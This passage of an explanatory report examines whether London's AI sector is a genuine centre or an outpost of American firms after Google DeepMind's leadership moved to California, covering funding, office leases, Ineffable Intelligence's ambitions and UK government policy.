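| Inherent | $50m | Index Ventures, Radical Ventures | AI for science |
| Parker-Holder's lab | $500m, in talks in August | Index Ventures, in talks | Not announced |

Bradshaw's "billions" is therefore reasonable, especially if the total includes Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1bn in May 2026. Isomorphic is an unusual alumni company, though, because it started inside Alphabet and Hassabis still runs it.

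### The case for London as a centre

British AI companies raised a record $9.6bn in the first half of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and London companies took 98% of it. The number of funding rounds fell slightly, from 74 to 69. The boom depends on investors' faith in very few companies. Knight Frank reports that five companies took 84% of the money. Isomorphic and Ineffable alone account for about a third.

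AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of offices in London in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in the whole of 2025, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). City AM's *King's Cross puts London on the AI map* cites a forecast by the property company CBRE that AI companies could occupy 4m square feet by 2033, up from 1.5m now. Google has also opened Platform 37, a 330-metre-long building beside King's Cross station, named after the move that made DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, famous in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

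OpenAI took 88,500 square feet at King's Cross, enough for 544 people, and has named London its largest research hub outside the United States, according to TechRound. OpenAI seems to have signed the lease in April 2026. TechRound says the office opened then, but *The new Square Mile* reported in July that the company would move in the following year. Anthropic took 158,000 square feet nearby. MoneyWeek says this quadruples its British staff from 200 to 800, but 800 is the office's capacity, not the number of people Anthropic has hired.

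These jobs pay well. Anthropic advertised a London post for a machine learning research engineer at £260,000 to £630,000, when the average for similar work in the city was about £102,000.

MoneyWeek also reports that London has 20,000 AI engineers, more than twice as many as any other European city, and more AI companies with at least 50 employees than San Francisco. The comparison with San Francisco is less impressive than it sounds because it counts a company of 50 people the same as one of several thousand, and the largest companies are in California.

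### The case for the outpost view

An outpost does research for an owner whose top decision-makers are in another country. By that definition, the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic are outposts, however many scientists work there, and Google DeepMind has been one since at least August. Gapper calls this the Wimbledon effect, after the tennis tournament that Britain hosts and foreigners usually win.

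The same is partly true of the money. Saul Klein, co-founder of the King's Cross venture capital firm Phoenix Court, told Gapper that start-ups in its portfolio were about to attract $2bn of later-stage investment, only about 10% of it from UK investors. Klein's estimate covers one firm's companies rather than London as a whole, but the investors in the largest rounds suggest a similar pattern. European public money may not fill the gap either, as the newsletter reported that the EU's Scaleup Europe fund looked less likely to be able to invest in British companies.

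Foreign investment matters less than foreign management. An American fund with a minority stake doesn't usually decide what a laboratory works on, and DeepMind had American and Hong Kong investors while it was independent. The risk of foreign control comes later, when those investors want to sell and the buyer with the most money is a large American company.

The arrival of the American labs also makes it harder for local companies to keep engineers and find offices. A start-up that can pay an engineer £102,000 will struggle to keep one whom Anthropic wants. TechCrunch found that some British founders have had to raise more money to keep up. Rents for the best office space in King's Cross have risen 18% in three years, and only 0.9% of conventional office space there is vacant. But high salaries also give researchers less reason to leave for California, and some of those who stay will later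 start companies in London.

For many in the district, the clearest warning came in June 2026, when an American export-control order cut off access to Anthropic's most powerful models. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* notes that British companies had already started building on one of them when a foreign decision took it away overnight. Anthropic's large London office didn't prevent this. Robin Klein, another founder of Phoenix Court, concluded that Europe can't simply rent its AI and has to build and keep some of its own.

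The dependence is older than the current boom. Around 2024, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published an essay citing a 2023 calculation of Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers. The share was 7.2% with DeepMind included and 1.9% without it. The calculation predates the current wave of alumni companies, but it shows how much of Britain's reputation in AI research rested on one Google-owned laboratory.

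### Is Ineffable building a frontier model?

Ineffable is the best test of Bradshaw's claim that no former lieutenant is building a homegrown UK frontier model. Silver counts as a lieutenant. According to The Decoder, he joined DeepMind shortly after it started, made key contributions to AlphaGo and later played a central role in building Gemini.

Silver's new company is betting on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a reward if it goes well, and becomes more likely to do it again. AlphaZero, another of his projects at DeepMind, learned chess and Go this way by playing against itself, without studying any human games. A language model such as Gemini, by contrast, first learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of human writing.

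Ineffable wants to extend the method to everything. Its stated mission is to create "a superlearner that discovers all knowledge from its own experience", according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), an announcement by the company's lawyers, Cooley. Existing frontier labs also use reinforcement learning, but on models that have already learned from human text. The difficulty for Ineffable is the reward, because a game of Go has a winner, whereas it may take years of experiments to find out whether a new idea in biology is correct.

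Investors valued Ineffable Intelligence at about $5bn in April 2026, before it had a product. In September it added six "cofounders", four of them from Google DeepMind. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, classes it as a "neolab", one of the next generation of frontier AI companies. Cooley also calls it a frontier lab, and Computer Weekly a "British frontier" company.

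These descriptions are about what Ineffable hopes to do. If a frontier lab must already train frontier models, Ineffable doesn't qualify. Its announcements have been about money, staff and computing power, and it has not shown a model that competes with Gemini. Bradshaw's claim holds under this definition, and also if he meant large language models, which Ineffable is avoiding.

Bradshaw's claim that nobody "is building" a frontier model fails if trying to build one is enough. Superintelligence would be well beyond any current frontier model, so a company trying to build it is trying to build something at the frontier, and Silver could answer that he is doing so. The claim fairly describes what London had produced by July 2026 but is a poor guide to what its researchers were attempting. Ineffable could also succeed without meeting either definition, by producing a system that is superhuman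 at one kind of science and useless for anything else.

Calling Ineffable "homegrown" is also debatable. Silver, who has left Google, runs the company from London, but two American firms led its funding round. Google and Nvidia also invested, according to Muvija M of Reuters. Ineffable will use Nvidia's chips through Google's cloud business, Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

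Recursive is harder to classify, and both Britain and the United States could claim any frontier model it builds. Tech.eu calls it London-based, but it has offices in London and San Francisco, and the World Economic Forum's *Recursive Superintelligence* lists its headquarters as the United States. When the company announced a $410m computing deal in July, Amazon (2026) published the news from San Francisco.

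### What Britain lost in August 2026

*London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg column carried by ThePrint, responds to the top job at Google DeepMind moving to California. It argues that countries should care where a company's boss works because the company makes its big decisions there, other senior jobs tend to end up nearby, and those people attract more businesses in the same industry. DeepMind had been an unusual exception among foreign takeovers because it gained control of Alphabet's other AI work, which in the column's view turned a US takeover into a British one inside the company.

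The column then estimates the value of the loss. Alphabet was worth about $400bn when it bought DeepMind and has since gained roughly $4tn. If DeepMind represents only 1% of Alphabet's present value, it would be worth about $44bn, around 80 times what Google paid, and would rank in the top quarter of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock exchange.

The 1% is an assumption, and the columnist admits that it is hard to say how much of Alphabet's growth came from DeepMind. A larger problem is that an independent DeepMind would have been a different company. All its reported revenue in recent years came from the rest of Alphabet, and it had cited access to computing power as a reason for selling. Without Google it might have run out of money long before AlphaFold. The $44bn is better read as an illustration of how much can be at stake when a young company is sold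 than as a sum Britain lost.

The proposed remedy is to encourage British institutions and individuals to invest more in domestic companies, so that founders have less need for a foreign parent company or a New York listing. The column describes promises from buyers, such as SoftBank's pledge to add jobs in Cambridge when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016, as unreliable because they usually expire or leave room for evasion. More domestic capital would help, but in 2014 it would have had to come from people willing to fund years of research with no product.

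Some of the people Google DeepMind loses may stay in London. The four researchers and managers who left it for Ineffable, for example, will still be part of the city's AI industry if they work at Ineffable's London base.

### What the government has done

The government has tried to work with Google DeepMind and to build up alternatives to it. In December 2025 it agreed a partnership with the lab on science and clean energy, which Fortune called "sweeping". Four months later it launched Sovereign AI, a unit with a £500m fund for British AI companies. The unit also offers start-ups visas and access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the investment in Ineffable would help make Britain an "AI maker" and not just an "AI taker", according to Sovereign AI (2026).

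By August the fund was backing twelve companies, including Isomorphic, so the government counts a company that began inside Alphabet as a British AI company. The government has also announced a £1.1bn plan for AI hardware and let more than 100 research-led businesses directly sponsor visas for leading foreign scientists.

These sums are small next to the private money. The whole Sovereign AI fund is smaller than Ineffable's first funding round. The state-owned British Business Bank put $20m into that round, less than 2% of the total, and Sovereign AI also invested. A stake of that size is unlikely to give the government much say in whether Silver eventually sells. But since 2022 the National Security and Investment Act has allowed ministers to block takeovers of AI companies on security grounds. Ian Hogarth, a British investor, asked in 2018 whether the government should have stopped Google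 from buying DeepMind, and ministers could face the same question about Ineffable.

### What would settle the dispute

The clearest evidence against Bradshaw's claim would be a general-purpose model from a company led from Britain that independent tests ranked close to the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Ineffable might never produce one, even if its research goes well. More office leases would be weak evidence either way, because American labs would probably keep expanding in London whether it is a centre or an outpost.

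Who owns the alumni companies in five or ten years will matter just as much. If Ineffable lists its shares in London, or stays independent with Silver in charge, Britain will have kept what it lost with DeepMind. If an American company buys it and later moves the top job, the outpost view will look right. Another test is whether a British lab could keep training its models if an American supplier cut it off. That depends on how much computing power the government's hardware plan and supercomputers can provide.
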